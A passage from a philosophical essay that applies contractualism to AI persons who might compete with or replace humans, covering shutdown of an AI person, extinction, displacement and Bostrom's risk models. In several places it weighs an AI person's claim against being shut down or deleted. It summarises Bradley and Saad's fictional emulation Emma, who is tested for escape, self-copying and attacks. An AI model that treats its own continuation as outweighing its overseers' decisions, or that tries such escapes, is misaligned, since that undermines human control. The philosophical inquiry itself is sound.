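At the second step, Bo counts on all five views. He exists now, he will have existed whichever option we choose, and if we shut him down, he suffers a loss in an outcome where he exists. His claim is now an ordinary comparative one rather than an existential one, because he would be worse off than he would otherwise be, so the weight *w* no longer applies. If we simply compare the sizes of their losses, his 400 years outweigh Ana's 40. Scanlon might say that each of them stands to lose their life and that their complaints are roughly equal, in which case a fair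 procedure such as a coin toss might be appropriate. But if the company has built ten Bos who could all run on Ana's share, their greater number would break the tie against her.

A company that couldn't justify Replace in a single act might therefore reach the same result by building Bo and waiting for a shortage. This could happen even if the company sincerely believed, when it built Bo, that there would be enough power for both.

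Ana can object before the second step. If a principle allows companies to create beings who will need what existing people live on, existing people will sometimes lose it. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a shortage, and Bo would win if it happened. Ana's expected loss is then 10 years. Unless existential claims have weight, the only complaint on the other side is the company's, which loses a project. If they do have weight, Bo's claim counts for more than Ana's expected loss if *w* exceeds 0.025. Discounting Ana's complaint for risk therefore lowers the threshold to a quarter of what it was when the company planned to kill her outright.

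The company might offer to set aside enough power for Ana's 40 years and promise never to give it to Bo. Gustafsson's first case is a warning against plans like this, which depend on our doing something at the second step that we may then have good reason not to do. Bo never agreed to the promise, and he would die if the company kept it. He wouldn't have existed without the promise, but on Finneron-Burns's view we can't count his existence as compensation, because that view protected Ana by treating existence as no benefit.

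So a reserve for Ana is defensible only if Bo has enough as well. Before building him, the company could secure a power supply for him that doesn't draw on anyone else's. I don't think Ana could reasonably reject a principle that permitted creation on these terms, and Bo would have no grounds to object either. Similarly, we expect parents to provide for their children without taking the neighbours' food.

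If the company builds Bo without providing for him, it wrongs Ana by putting her at risk, but this doesn't weaken Bo's claim, because he didn't choose to be created. The company should first use whatever power and money it has to meet both claims. If it can't, Ana and Bo are two innocent parties with competing claims. So it matters a great deal that Ana can object before the company creates Bo, when her objection has much less to compete with.

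### Creating claimants in order to win

A more cynical company could create beings because they would have claims. Suppose 100 people share a power supply equally, so each gets 1%. A company that wants more of the supply builds 900 AI persons who will work for it. If the supply is then divided equally among all 1,000 persons, each of the original people gets 0.1%. Each AI person can truthfully say that it needs its share, and through them the company has gained 90% of the supply without directly taking anything from anyone.

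Any of the original 100 could reasonably reject a principle that allows the company to enlarge its side by creating copies. Under such a principle, nobody's share of anything would be secure, because anyone with enough hardware could reduce it at any time. Forbidding the practice would only deny the company this way of enlarging its side, which is a much smaller burden. The copies can't object to a principle that would have prevented their existence, unless existential claims count. But once they exist, they can object to being deleted to restore the original shares, and the original people can't dismiss them.

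The company's motive matters here about as much as the motives of the two officials who signed the same eviction order. The original people lose just as much whether the company builds the 900 in order to outnumber people or builds them for an innocent purpose and fails to provide for them, but they have more to resent in the first case.

This argument need not forbid people to have children, even though every child also gains a claim on what others share. A ban on having children would burden would-be parents far more than a company would be burdened by having to provide for its AI persons. Human populations also grow slowly enough for institutions to adjust. If a couple could have 900 children overnight and expect the neighbours to feed them, the neighbours would have a similar complaint.

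### Keeping Ana safe without wronging Bo

Even if the company provides for Bo, Ana might worry that he will take her share anyway, particularly if he is more capable than she is. The company could try to prevent this, but Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that doing so creates a conflict between safety and ethical treatment. The leading approach to making AI safe is alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that fit human values, and aligning an AI being that deserves moral consideration could easily wrong it.

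Their main example is Emma, a fictional computer emulation of a human brain. The company OpenMind creates her in the 2080s from scans of thousands of volunteers. To test her, OpenMind repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and watches whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It links unwanted thoughts to stress and fear until she stops having them, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. After about 10 million years of experience for Emma, which take just under two calendar years, OpenMind releases her for limited use. Many copies of her then go through about 10 billion more years of testing.

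Doing this to a human would plainly be wrong. Bradley and Saad set out ten challenges of this kind, including wrongful destruction, systematic deception and brainwashing, and argue that OpenMind would have to answer all of them. They focus first on brain emulations, because nobody yet profits from ignoring their interests, and then ask whether the same challenges apply to advanced successors of today's language models. They don't predict that a typical system would suffer everything Emma does, or claim that such beings can't be aligned ethically.

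If they are right, creating Bo can put the company in a position where it will probably wrong someone. If it leaves him as he is, it exposes Ana to a danger that she could reasonably reject. If it treats him as OpenMind treats Emma, it does things to him that he could reasonably reject. The company can avoid both by never building him, and nobody has a comparative claim against that choice. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, and that we should delay until we have resolved the ethical problems. But they warn that it may be unrealistic to avoid creating such beings, or that we may not have that option for long.

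A company might hope to avoid the conflict by designing Bo from the start to want nothing that belongs to Ana. It would then have no earlier values of his to override, so in one sense it wouldn't be brainwashing him. Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose creating digital minds who are motivated to uphold a division of resources. Whether Bo has a complaint depends on the rest of his design. If he wants a life of his own and just has no wish to rob people, he is in the same position as most decent humans, and it is hard to see what he could object to. If he is content to have nothing, or can't ask whether he is getting a fair share, he could have a complaint about his status, as Moravec's happy robots would, even if his designers have made sure that he never makes it.

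## What existing people can object to in four kinds of replacement

Ana's objection was that she would lose forty years of life. But AI beings could replace humanity without shortening anyone's life. A regime might sterilise Ana, AI companies might gradually buy up everything her descendants would need, or she and everyone else might decide not to have children. Whether she could reject principles permitting these things depends on what else counts as an objection.

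### What people stand to lose

In her thesis, Finneron-Burns lists four reasons for regretting human extinction. It would prevent billions of happy people from being born, and it would end intelligent life and civilisation. It might also bring pain and early death to the people alive at the time, or leave them in despair at having no descendants or future for their work. She excludes the first reason because those people would never exist, and the second because it is impersonal. She admits that she struggles to find the second compelling, and asks who would be affected by the end of civilisation if no one were left to appreciate it.

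The two reasons she excludes are the ones AI successors would address, since the successors could be happy and could carry on intelligent life. So someone who argues that replacement is better than ordinary extinction because minds and culture would continue may be right about the outcome, but has not answered anyone's complaint.

The reasons she accepts cover several kinds of loss, of which death is the simplest. A woman who dies at 40 instead of 83 loses 43 years of life, and this is a loss to her whatever the world gains from it. A painless death would remove her objection to suffering but not her main objection, which is to losing those years.

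Control over one's body is a matter of claims and status as much as well-being. A man of 70 who had grown-up children and wanted no more might never notice if a doctor secretly sterilised him, but he could still object that somebody else had decided what to do with his body. Losing the choice to have children is a separate ground for objection, because a government could prevent people from having children without touching anyone, for example by imprisoning couples who had a baby. Many people want to raise children more than almost anything else, and Finneron-Burns treats infringing the choice to have them as very serious, though she allows that strong enough reasons could justify limits on it.

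People also need food, power and somewhere to live, and losing these obviously affects their well-being. The effect of losing self-government is less obvious, because people can live comfortably under rulers they cannot question or remove. Moravec's pensioners might live this way if human voters lost control of the robot companies. Even if the decisions were good, the pensioners could object that others made every important decision about their lives without having to answer to them. This objection is personal because it concerns their status.

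### Projects that need a future

People can also object to losing the future that their projects depend on. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our natural lives, but that the earth and everyone on it will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He asks whether scientists would still look for a cure for cancer and whether couples would still want children. He argues that other people living on after us, which he calls "the afterlife", matters more to us in some respects than our own survival.

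Publishers Weekly's *Death and the Afterlife* describes Scheffler's other scenario, in which humanity becomes infertile and the people now alive are the last. This is closer to imposed childlessness. Since nobody dies early, any despair must come from the prospect that nobody will come after them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his prediction of "apathy, anomie, and despair" and a widespread loss of conviction that many activities are worth doing. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, the activities at risk include medical research, political activism and protecting the environment, and possibly art and the pleasures of food and drink.

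A chemist who says it would be a pity if nobody did chemistry any more is giving an impersonal reason. If she says her own twenty years of work will now lead nowhere, her reason is personal, because it is about her life. Scanlon's admirer of the Grand Canyon could similarly object to a principle that stopped her from acting on what she cares about.

It is hard to say how strong this objection is. Nobody has tested Scheffler's prediction, and most people stay interested in their work while believing that humanity will end one day, so how soon the end comes must matter a great deal. Some people would also find other things to do. A researcher who gave up on curing cancer might find as much meaning in her friends and her garden, and her life as a whole might go no worse, even if she had good reason to lament what had happened. So losing a future for one's projects seems a weaker objection than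 losing one's life. But even if her life would not be ruined, it is enough for her objection that others are taking something important from her without a comparable reason.

The chemist's objection also stands if other people don't share it, such as an engineer who would be delighted to see AI successors. Finneron-Burns notes that rejection need not be unanimous, and that a principle fails if people in one standpoint have a legitimate complaint against it.

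### Killing and sterilisation

Finneron-Burns considers a principle that would permit killing everyone capable of reproduction. Those people could reject it because they do not want to die. Forbidding the killing would disappoint anyone who hoped to see the successors, but that is far less serious than losing one's life. On her view, the successors have no complaint, since they would never exist. Existing people can therefore easily reject a principle that permits replacement by killing.

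Her example of forced sterilisation is a policy of removing every woman's ovaries and every man's testicles. People could object to the pain, the interference with their bodies, and the loss of any chance of having children. A painless method would remove the first objection, but she thinks the others would be enough.

She then supposes that someone sterilises people painlessly and without their knowledge, so that they suffer no distress. She still thinks this would wrong them, because it shows disrespect and because the agreement in Scanlon's test is hypothetical, so people can have a complaint without knowing what is happening to them. Her objection to imposed childlessness therefore doesn't rest only on psychological harm, which a regime could avoid by deceiving people.

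In practice the secrecy wouldn't last, because couples would notice that nobody was conceiving. Even before then, the principle would frighten people, just as a rule that let doctors take organs from healthy patients would. Anyone offered a vaccine would have reason to worry about what was in it.

A subtler regime might leave everyone now alive fertile but alter them so that their children would be infertile. Adults could still become parents, but they would lose the chance of grandchildren, and the regime would have interfered with their bodies. The children would have a stronger complaint, because they would lack an ability that most people want at some point. The regime couldn't defend itself by saying that the children owe it their existence, just as Hilary couldn't say this to Ian, her blind son.

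The children can object that somebody took away their choice about having children in order to end the human species. The regime could reply, more plausibly, that many infertile people live excellent lives, but the children's objection does not depend on their lives being bad. The objection does not apply to a parent who passes on a condition that causes infertility, since the parent's purpose is to have a child.

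Finneron-Burns says that only very strong reasons for sterilising people could overcome their objections. Merely possible successors can't supply such reasons on her view, but existing AI persons might. Suppose 10 million humans and 10 million AI persons share an island with enough power for 25 million persons. If every human couple had four children, there would be 20 million humans in the next generation, and 30 million persons on the island even after the parents had died. The AI persons could object to a principle that set no limit on births, just as the humans could object to one that set no limit on copies. But if every couple had three children, there would be 15 million humans and 10 million AI persons, which the island can support. Existing AI persons could therefore justify a limit on births, but not a total ban, and only if they accepted a similar limit on copies.

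### Whether successors would carry on our projects

Finneron-Burns's cases concern extinction without successors. Successors wouldn't bring back the people who were killed, or give sterilised people the children they wanted. But they might lessen the loss people suffer when their projects have no future, though some projects would be easier to hand over than others.

| Project | What AI successors could do with it |
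| --- | --- |
| A theory of all physical forces | Finish it, perhaps sooner than humans would |
| A cure for cancer | Find it, but with no human patients left to treat |
| Ending an injustice between two human peoples | Remember it, but not put it right |
| A language, a cuisine or a religion | Preserve it, and perhaps practise some of it |
| A family line | Continue it only if people think of the successors as descendants |

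The physicist has the least to regret. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, compares projects like hers to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a win they don't live to see. Science suits this comparison because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, that each generation can bring closer. Art has no such goal to finish, so we can ask only whether it is worth continuing. Knutzen imagines human runners, but the goal doesn't seem to require them. If an AI being reached it, a physicist could reasonably say that her work had contributed to the result.

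Scheffler would probably find successors less consoling. As Knutzen explains, Scheffler thinks we are attached to a form of life with its own culture and history, and that part of valuing something is wanting it to be preserved. Even a brilliant civilisation of machines might preserve very little of what we love. Knutzen emphasises progress, so his account gives people more reason to welcome capable successors. But he stresses that we can want a project to succeed without caring whether we contributed to it, so the value he describes is impersonal and gives nobody grounds for complaint.

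In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that humanity would end if AI or uploaded minds replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. But the philosopher Toby Ord says his use of "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create, and Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originates on Earth.

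She recognises that people who care about human bodies need to explain why bodies matter, apart from what humans do with them. She suggests an answer based on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may make no difference to the universe whether humans or robots write the music, but it can matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

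A contractualist can use this suggestion, because a reason based on what matters to somebody can be personal. But it needs limits. A man may want his own people's language to survive, but he can't reasonably object merely because his neighbours' children speak another one. Similarly, people may object to a principle that would end their own kind, but kinship doesn't entitle them to demand that no other kind of person exist.

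The choice of how to define extinction doesn't affect Finneron-Burns's verdicts on killing and sterilisation. If Ord is right and humanity survives in its successors, the woman who dies at 40 has still lost 43 years. Finneron-Burns's own definition doesn't make replacement wrong either, because she thinks an extinction can be wrong only if it wrongs someone. So successors weaken at most one of the objections to imposed childlessness, and the others seem sufficient.

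### Displacement

Finneron-Burns doesn't discuss displacement. Her closest case is an asteroid that causes extinction. She says the extinction would not be wrong, because an asteroid is not an agent, although it could be wrong for people to do nothing if they could have prevented the impact. Displacement would happen through purchases, laws and decisions about what to build, though people who call succession inevitable sometimes talk about it as if it were an asteroid too. If AI beings can assess reasons, they are agents and can wrong the people they crowd out. If they can't, they are more like the asteroid, and the responsibility lies with the people who built them or failed to stop them.

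A more serious difficulty is that each step may be harmless. Suppose a thousand households share a power supply of 20,000 units. Each household uses 20 units and needs 10 to live decently. An AI company buys 500 units, which reduces each household's share by half a unit, and nobody minds much. After thirty such purchases, each household has 5 units left, half of what it needs.

Contractualists assess principles rather than single purchases. No single purchase gives anyone a serious complaint, but a principle that permits every purchase with a small effect permits all thirty, and a household living under it loses 15 units and can no longer keep warm. An alternative principle might permit purchases only while every household has secure access to 10 units. The companies could then buy 10,000 units between them, and any company that wanted more would have to generate its own power. This might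 be expensive, but the household's complaint is much stronger than the company's, so the household can reasonably reject the first principle.

This comparison changes if the buyers are AI persons who need the power to keep running, because they might lose as much as the households. As in Ana's case, the best time to object would be before anyone created them without a power supply.

Displacement may also be very slow. If it takes two hundred years, nobody alive today will go cold because of it, and people now can object only for the sake of their own projects and their hopes for their families. The most serious objections will belong to people born near the end. Displacement will always produce such people, because it ends with humans who can't get what they need, whereas the last humans in a sterilised world might live in luxury. They could complain even if they would never have been born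 without the events that impoverished them, just as people sickened by an old energy policy could.

Suppose instead that AI beings hold all the political power, but every household keeps 50 units permanently. This is not displacement, because the humans can sustain themselves. They could still reasonably reject a principle that allows people to lose all power over their government as long as they remain comfortable. If the supply stopped, they would have no way to restore it. In the example of the power market, households that could change the law would probably do so after the tenth or fifteenth purchase. People can therefore object to losing self-government in its own right, and also because it makes losing their resources more likely.

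AI persons would have a claim to self-government too. If a country contained 1,000 humans and 9,000 AI persons with one vote each, the humans would be outvoted on many questions, and they could hardly insist on a permanent veto over all those questions. But they could insist that no majority may vote away what a minority needs to live. The AI persons would have reason to want the same protection if they were the minority.

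### When everyone agrees

Finneron-Burns thinks that humans could cause their own extinction without wronging anyone if everyone chose it voluntarily and it infringed no one's rights. She says that probably no one could reasonably reject a principle permitting this, though she struggles to imagine a real policy that would meet her conditions.

So existing people can reject principles that permit killing, imposed childlessness or displacement, which cover most of the ways anyone could bring replacement about. But on her account, they can't reject a principle that permits replacement only if everyone freely agrees to it. This leaves open how far anything short of full agreement would be enough, which matters because people disagree a great deal about AI successors.

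Unanimous agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Scanlon's test doesn't depend on what people actually accept. The alternative, a principle forbidding voluntary succession, would require at least some people to have children they did not want. A woman subject to it could object to bearing and raising a child for the sake of the species. If nobody else wants the species to continue, no living person has a comparable objection to allowing succession. Finneron-Burns observes that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans, and she isn't sure that any value of humanity could outweigh the suffering of the people who make it up.

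But the agreement of all the adults alive today would not be enough. Suppose everyone freely stops having children at the end of 2050. The youngest person alive was born that December and did not agree to this. She turns 18 in 2068, and she and others her age could still have children for about twenty-five years after that. So the agreement can't be unanimous before 2068. Until then, the older generations must not make the choice for them by, for example, handing over the farms and hospitals that a new generation would need.

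Even then, she may not be as free as her parents were. She has grown up as the youngest person in the world, and there may be very few people her age nearby she could start a family with. If she decides to have a child, that child will have even fewer contemporaries. She can't reasonably complain that her parents gave her no younger sister, because having another child would have burdened them too much. But she could complain if they had planned everything assuming she would agree with them.

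She would be 80 at the end of 2130, with no younger humans to nurse her or grow her food. In a voluntary extinction without successors, this would be a powerful objection, and people might reasonably reject any principle that left the last generation to starve. AI successors could answer it by running the farms and caring for the old, so voluntary succession is easier to justify than voluntary extinction.

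But the last humans would be few, frail and completely dependent on those successors, and could do nothing if the care stopped. They could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the handover without some assurance that the care would continue. If the successors are persons, they would also have to be willing to provide the care, since nobody could justify creating persons who had no choice but to care for others.

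### Claims of the dead

Living people can give up their objections, but on Scanlon's view we also owe justification to the dead, who can't give up theirs. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the people who sacrificed their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

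They base this on what they call the Unfinished Business Account, which shares its name with Knutzen's paper but is about wronging particular people. On this account, if someone makes a great sacrifice that morality didn't require, reasonably judging that it will enable somebody else to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good. Their main example is Michael, who gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. It is natural to think that Jeff has wronged Michael and not just harmed himself.

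Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that the account does not make clear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. This matters for people who choose not to have children. Jeff wasted what Michael gave him, but a childless woman whose ancestors fought for her freedom may use it every day of her life, and it isn't obvious that she wastes it by not passing it on.

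According to Kaczmarek and Beard's reply to her, she also denies that we betray anyone's trust, because trust requires a prior agreement and we have none with our forebears. On this view, if I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will start a college fund for their children, they don't betray my trust by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray it, because I trusted them to respond to the moral reasons that my sacrifice created, and this doesn't require an agreement. But the neighbours may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own and might be too much to ask.

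This reply still allows that the dead have claims, but it makes those claims look easy to override. If wanting a new kitchen badly enough can justify disappointing a benefactor, wanting not to have children surely can too. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that obligations to the past can be decisive only if they are broadly in line with our long-term interests and consistent with our idea of a good life. If everybody freely preferred a life without children, an obligation to have them would seem to fail this condition. The claims of the dead would then be weakest in the unanimous case, the case they were supposed to settle.

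Another dispute concerns who would benefit if humanity continued. Finneron-Burns suggests it must be either humanity itself or the future people who would have good lives, and says the second answer assumes that existing can benefit someone. Kaczmarek and Beard accept this assumption but deny that it begs the question against contractualists. They claim that a future full of good lives would make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and that the people who made those sacrifices are the ones with the complaint. Their argument doesn't include the claim that we have a moral reason to create people for those people's sake.

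One argument for the assumption that existing can benefit us is that we are grateful to people like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped avert a nuclear exchange during the Cold War. Many of us would never have been born if there had been such a war, so if existing can't benefit us, it is hard to see what he did for us. The example is not conclusive, because we can admire Petrov without having benefited ourselves, and we can be grateful for what he did for our parents.

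Kaczmarek and Beard's argument gives merely possible beings an indirect way to matter. A dead soldier can complain that we failed to create a being, even though the being itself can't. This is awkward if the beings are AI successors. Suppose that human descendants would live at level 60 and AI successors at level 100, and that the sacrifices of earlier generations made both futures possible. The successors would then seem to make those sacrifices more worthwhile than our own descendants would. Kaczmarek and Beard can't easily reply that the soldier was thinking of human grandchildren, because they say the wrong lies in disregarding the reasons a sacrifice gives us, not in acting against the benefactor's wishes.

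They could say that some sacrifices only make sense as sacrifices for humans. A doctor who died studying malaria did nothing for beings who can't catch it. But people who died for peace or for the freedom to do science arguably helped make AI possible. In their case, the account might support voluntary succession instead of condemning it.

It would not support forcing anyone to make way. Kaczmarek and Beard say that we can't oblige people to accept a greater sacrifice than their benefactor accepted. This limit would not protect us against the claims of people who gave their lives, since our deaths would be no greater a sacrifice than theirs. But Kaczmarek and Beard also count what we would lose, and very few people's idea of a good life includes dying or being sterilised to make an ancestor's sacrifice more worthwhile.

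## Disagreement and risk among existing people

People are very unlikely to agree unanimously to voluntary succession. Some would welcome AI successors, some would refuse them, and many have never thought about it. They are also unlikely to know in advance whether replacement will happen. AI companies are building systems that might cure diseases or kill everyone, and people disagree widely about the odds. So contractualists have to decide how much a minority's refusal matters, and how strongly someone can object to a replacement that may never happen.

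### Whether one refusal is enough

Suppose 99% of the 8 billion people alive want to leave the world to AI successors, and 80 million refuse. The majority's agreement doesn't make it permissible to replace the rest, because Scanlon's test isn't a vote. But a refusal doesn't count for much by itself. A man who refuses only because he finds robots ugly has no generic reason for refusing. A woman who refuses because the plan would prevent her from having children does have one, and it would be equally strong if nobody else shared it or if she were too frightened to mention it.

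If 99% of people accept replacement by AI, they can give up their own objections but not those of the 1% who refuse, just as a surgeon may not operate on one patient because 99 others have agreed to the operation. But a person who refuses can object only to what the plan would do to her. She can reject a principle that permits sterilising her, but not one that permits her neighbours to remain childless, because the alternative would force them to have children. A single reasonable refusal is therefore enough to rule out replacement by killing or imposed childlessness, but the whole 1%, about 80 million people, would not be entitled to stop the others from choosing voluntary succession for themselves.

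Thomas Nagel worried that every possible principle might give someone grounds to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he was thinking of aid to the poor, where any principle may require too much of the rich or do too little for the destitute. AI could produce a similar deadlock if banning it would leave some people to die of diseases it could cure, while allowing it would put other people's lives at risk. Scanlon hopes to avoid deadlocks by comparing objections, so we need a way to compare a dying patient's objection with a healthy person's.

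### What a majority would owe to those who refuse

Someone who refuses to be replaced by AI can't demand that other people have children so that hers will have classmates. But the majority would owe her more than permission to have children of her own. We accept majority decisions about taxes partly because the losers can campaign for a different result next time. The losers of a vote on succession might never get another chance, because nobody could reverse a completed succession.

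Suppose the majority die childless and leave everything they own to AI successors, while the refusers, who are 1% of the population, keep 1% of the world's land and capital. Even with a share proportional to their numbers, 80 million people scattered across the world couldn't run the hospitals, ports and power stations that 8 billion people used to run, and they would soon depend on the successors for almost everything. Like the last generation in a unanimous succession, they could reasonably reject a handover that gave them no assurance of support. Leaving them enough to sustain themselves might reduce what the majority could leave to its successors by a few per cent, a much smaller burden than losing one's independence.

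The majority would also have to be open about its plans. Scanlon discusses a city whose officials need to remove hazardous waste. If they warn the public, some people will ignore the warnings out of curiosity and damage their lungs. If they remove the waste secretly, fewer people will be harmed, but the victims will have no chance to protect themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that contractualists favour the warnings, partly because everyone has reason not to want officials to hide important information from people they consider incompetent to assess it. Similarly, a government that expected the refusers to panic would have no right to hide its plans from them until the handover was irreversible.

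A majority might also choose succession without voting on it. Parliaments and courts could grant AI persons property, wages and votes one at a time, with a good reason at each step, until humans had lost most of their power. People who refuse succession couldn't reasonably object to persons having these rights, but they could object beforehand to creating so many new persons, as the original users of the shared power supply could.

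### What the sick and the old could say against a ban

People who will soon die without advanced AI have the most to lose from a ban on it. An opponent of a ban can argue that loyalty to people alive now differs from loyalty to the human species, and that people alive now would gain from faster medical progress even if AI made the species' future less secure.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops a detailed argument of this kind about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He considers only existing people and sets aside future generations and digital minds with moral status, so his calculations give no weight to the successors' lives. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

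In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

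Bostrom doesn't treat 97% as a recommendation, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and he builds more cautious models that often favour a pause of months or a few years once the technology is ready. But he thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

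Contractualists can't dismiss a dying patient's objection to a ban, because everyone has reason to want to stay alive. Bostrom rejects the "full cup" stance, which would discount the objection of a 90-year-old patient because he has already had a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that very old people value the time they have left, even in poor health.

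However, the patient needs medicine, so he has no objection to a principle that forbids replacing people but permits AI that discovers drugs. Bostrom accepts that if less advanced AI produced effective anti-ageing therapies, it could make sense to postpone superintelligence for much longer. So the patient's objection to forbidding superintelligence is serious only if no safer system could save him in time.

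### Judging a risk beforehand or by its result

To compare his objection with a healthy person's, we need to know how the chance of a harm affects the strength of a complaint against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with Bob, who lives in a city full of cars and benefits from them every day. One morning a driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault.

If we judge driving by its result, or *ex post*, Bob has lost decades of life so that others could travel more conveniently. His complaint is much stronger than theirs, so he can apparently reject any principle that permits driving. But almost every useful activity eventually kills someone, so this reasoning would require contractualists to forbid nearly all of them. If we judge driving beforehand, or *ex ante*, Bob had a very small chance of dying and many likely benefits, so he had no reasonable objection.

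Scanlon favoured the ex post approach in 1998 but later changed his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites his 2013 reply to a critic, along with 2015 papers by Frick and Kumar, as evidence that most contractualists now judge risks either ex ante or by some combination of ex ante and ex post assessment. Frick defends the ex ante view. He argues that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, measuring each claim by how much a policy improves the claimant's prospects.

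### A gamble for two people

Mina has 40 years left to live and Walter has one. If a company launches an advanced AI system, it will kill them both immediately with probability *p*, and otherwise each of them will live 10 years longer. Here we measure their objections only in years of life.

Launching gives Mina an expected 50 × (1 − *p*) years instead of 40, so it is a good bet for her if *p* is below 20%. It gives Walter an expected 11 × (1 − *p*) years instead of one, so his limit is about 91%. In general, someone with *L* years left who could gain *g* more should accept a risk of up to *g* / (*L* + *g*). Bostrom's 97% comes from the same formula, with a gain of 1,360 years.

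The table compares the two ways of judging and splits the ex post view into two cases. In one, the system causes many separate accidents in a large population of people like Mina and Walter, so some will die and others won't. In the other, either everyone dies together or no one does.

| Way of judging | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante | Mina gains 5 years and Walter 8.9, so neither objects to launching | Mina loses 15 years and Walter gains 4.5, so her objection to launching is stronger than his to a ban |
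| Ex post, separate accidents | Someone loses 40 years from launching, and no one loses more than 10 from a ban | The same, though more people die |
| Ex post, everyone or no one | Objections of 4 years to launching and 9 to a ban | Objections of 20 years to launching and 5 to a ban |

On the ex ante view, then, the company may launch when *p* is 10% but not when it is 50%. On the ex post view, if the accidents are separate, the company may not launch in either case. It would not be allowed to launch even at 0.1% if there were enough people that someone was sure to die, which is Bob's problem again.

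At 30%, Mina loses an expected 5 years if the company launches, but Walter loses an expected 6.7 if launching is banned. On the ex ante view, his objection is therefore stronger, and it remains so until *p* reaches about 33%. Between Mina's own limit of 20% and that point, a contractualist who measures objections this way would let the company risk her life, against her interests, for Walter's sake.

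This happens on a much larger scale with Bostrom's figures. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. For someone with an expected 40 years left, his formula gives a best waiting time of about 7.3 years, which would bring the risk to just under 10%. This average person would lose about 360 expected years if we launched now instead. But someone with an expected one year left would almost certainly die during the wait, and so would lose about 700 expected years by waiting. If we compared expected years one person at a time, we would have to launch immediately for the sake of a few dying patients, at a 50% risk of killing everybody.

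That result is hard to believe, but Scanlon's broad categories of harm offer a way to avoid it, since a person who loses 360 years and one who loses 700 have both lost a life's worth of time. Numbers can then break the tie in favour of waiting, because waiting would benefit far more people. If most people were as ill as Walter, the same tie-breaker would support launching early.

### When everyone dies together

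In the last row of the table, neither *p* = 10% nor *p* = 50% makes it certain that anyone will die. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains how this affects complaints judged by their result. If many people face separate risks, we can be confident that some will die, even though we don't know who. But if everyone's fate depends on a single event, we can't expect a particular number of deaths, so we should count everyone who might die and discount each person's complaint by the improbability of the harm.

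Curran writes about preventing harms, but her method also applies to imposing them. At *p* = 10%, Mina's possible loss of 40 years becomes a complaint of 4, while the 10 years she would miss under a ban become a complaint of 9. So the company may launch, just as it may on the ex ante view. But this version of the ex post view sets the limit at 20% instead of 33%, because each person who might die has a complaint of 40*p*, and each person who might miss extra years, including Walter, has one of 10 × (1 − *p*).

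Sharing one fate may seem fairer, because nobody gets extra years at the expense of those who died, as survivors do when deaths are separate. But if everyone dies, nobody's children survive and nobody carries on their work. If Mina counts this as equal to losing another 20 years of her own life, launching is worthwhile for her only if *p* is below about 14%. With separate accidents her children would probably survive, so she wouldn't have to count this loss in full.

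The distinction also matters for Bostrom's 97% figure. In a footnote, he says the probability of doom can more generally mean the expected fraction of people who die. So the figure could mean a 97% chance that all 8 billion people die, or a certainty that 7.76 billion die and 240 million survive. If nobody knows who the survivors will be, each person's prospects are the same in both cases, and the ex ante view permits both.

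An ex post view that measured complaints only in years would also permit the certain deaths, because each victim would lose 40 years while each survivor would otherwise miss 1,360. This seems clearly wrong. The victims could object that somebody killed them to make other people's lives longer, and the wish of a few hundred million people to live for centuries is no answer to that. The numbers would also favour the victims if we treated the two losses as equally serious.

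### Combining the two views

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has consequences so hard to accept that contractualists should judge risks ex post. A well-known difficulty is that it favors people when we know exactly how a decision will affect them. Suppose that a fault in an AI system will certainly kill one of a city's million residents, but nobody knows which. An executive can have it fixed only by giving up his bonus. If each resident would otherwise have 40 years left, each loses an expected 21 minutes, which is arguably less than the bonus is worth to the executive. The ex ante view would then let him keep the bonus, but he should obviously have the fault fixed.

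The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a pair of cases, one supporting each view. A city might permit its ambulances to speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. But few people think the city may forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in front of her, even if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Some contractualists therefore combine the two views. In the same way, people might reasonably accept a small general risk from AI, but once a company learns that a particular system is about to kill the inhabitants of a particular town, it can't defend itself by saying that the risk looked acceptable at the start.

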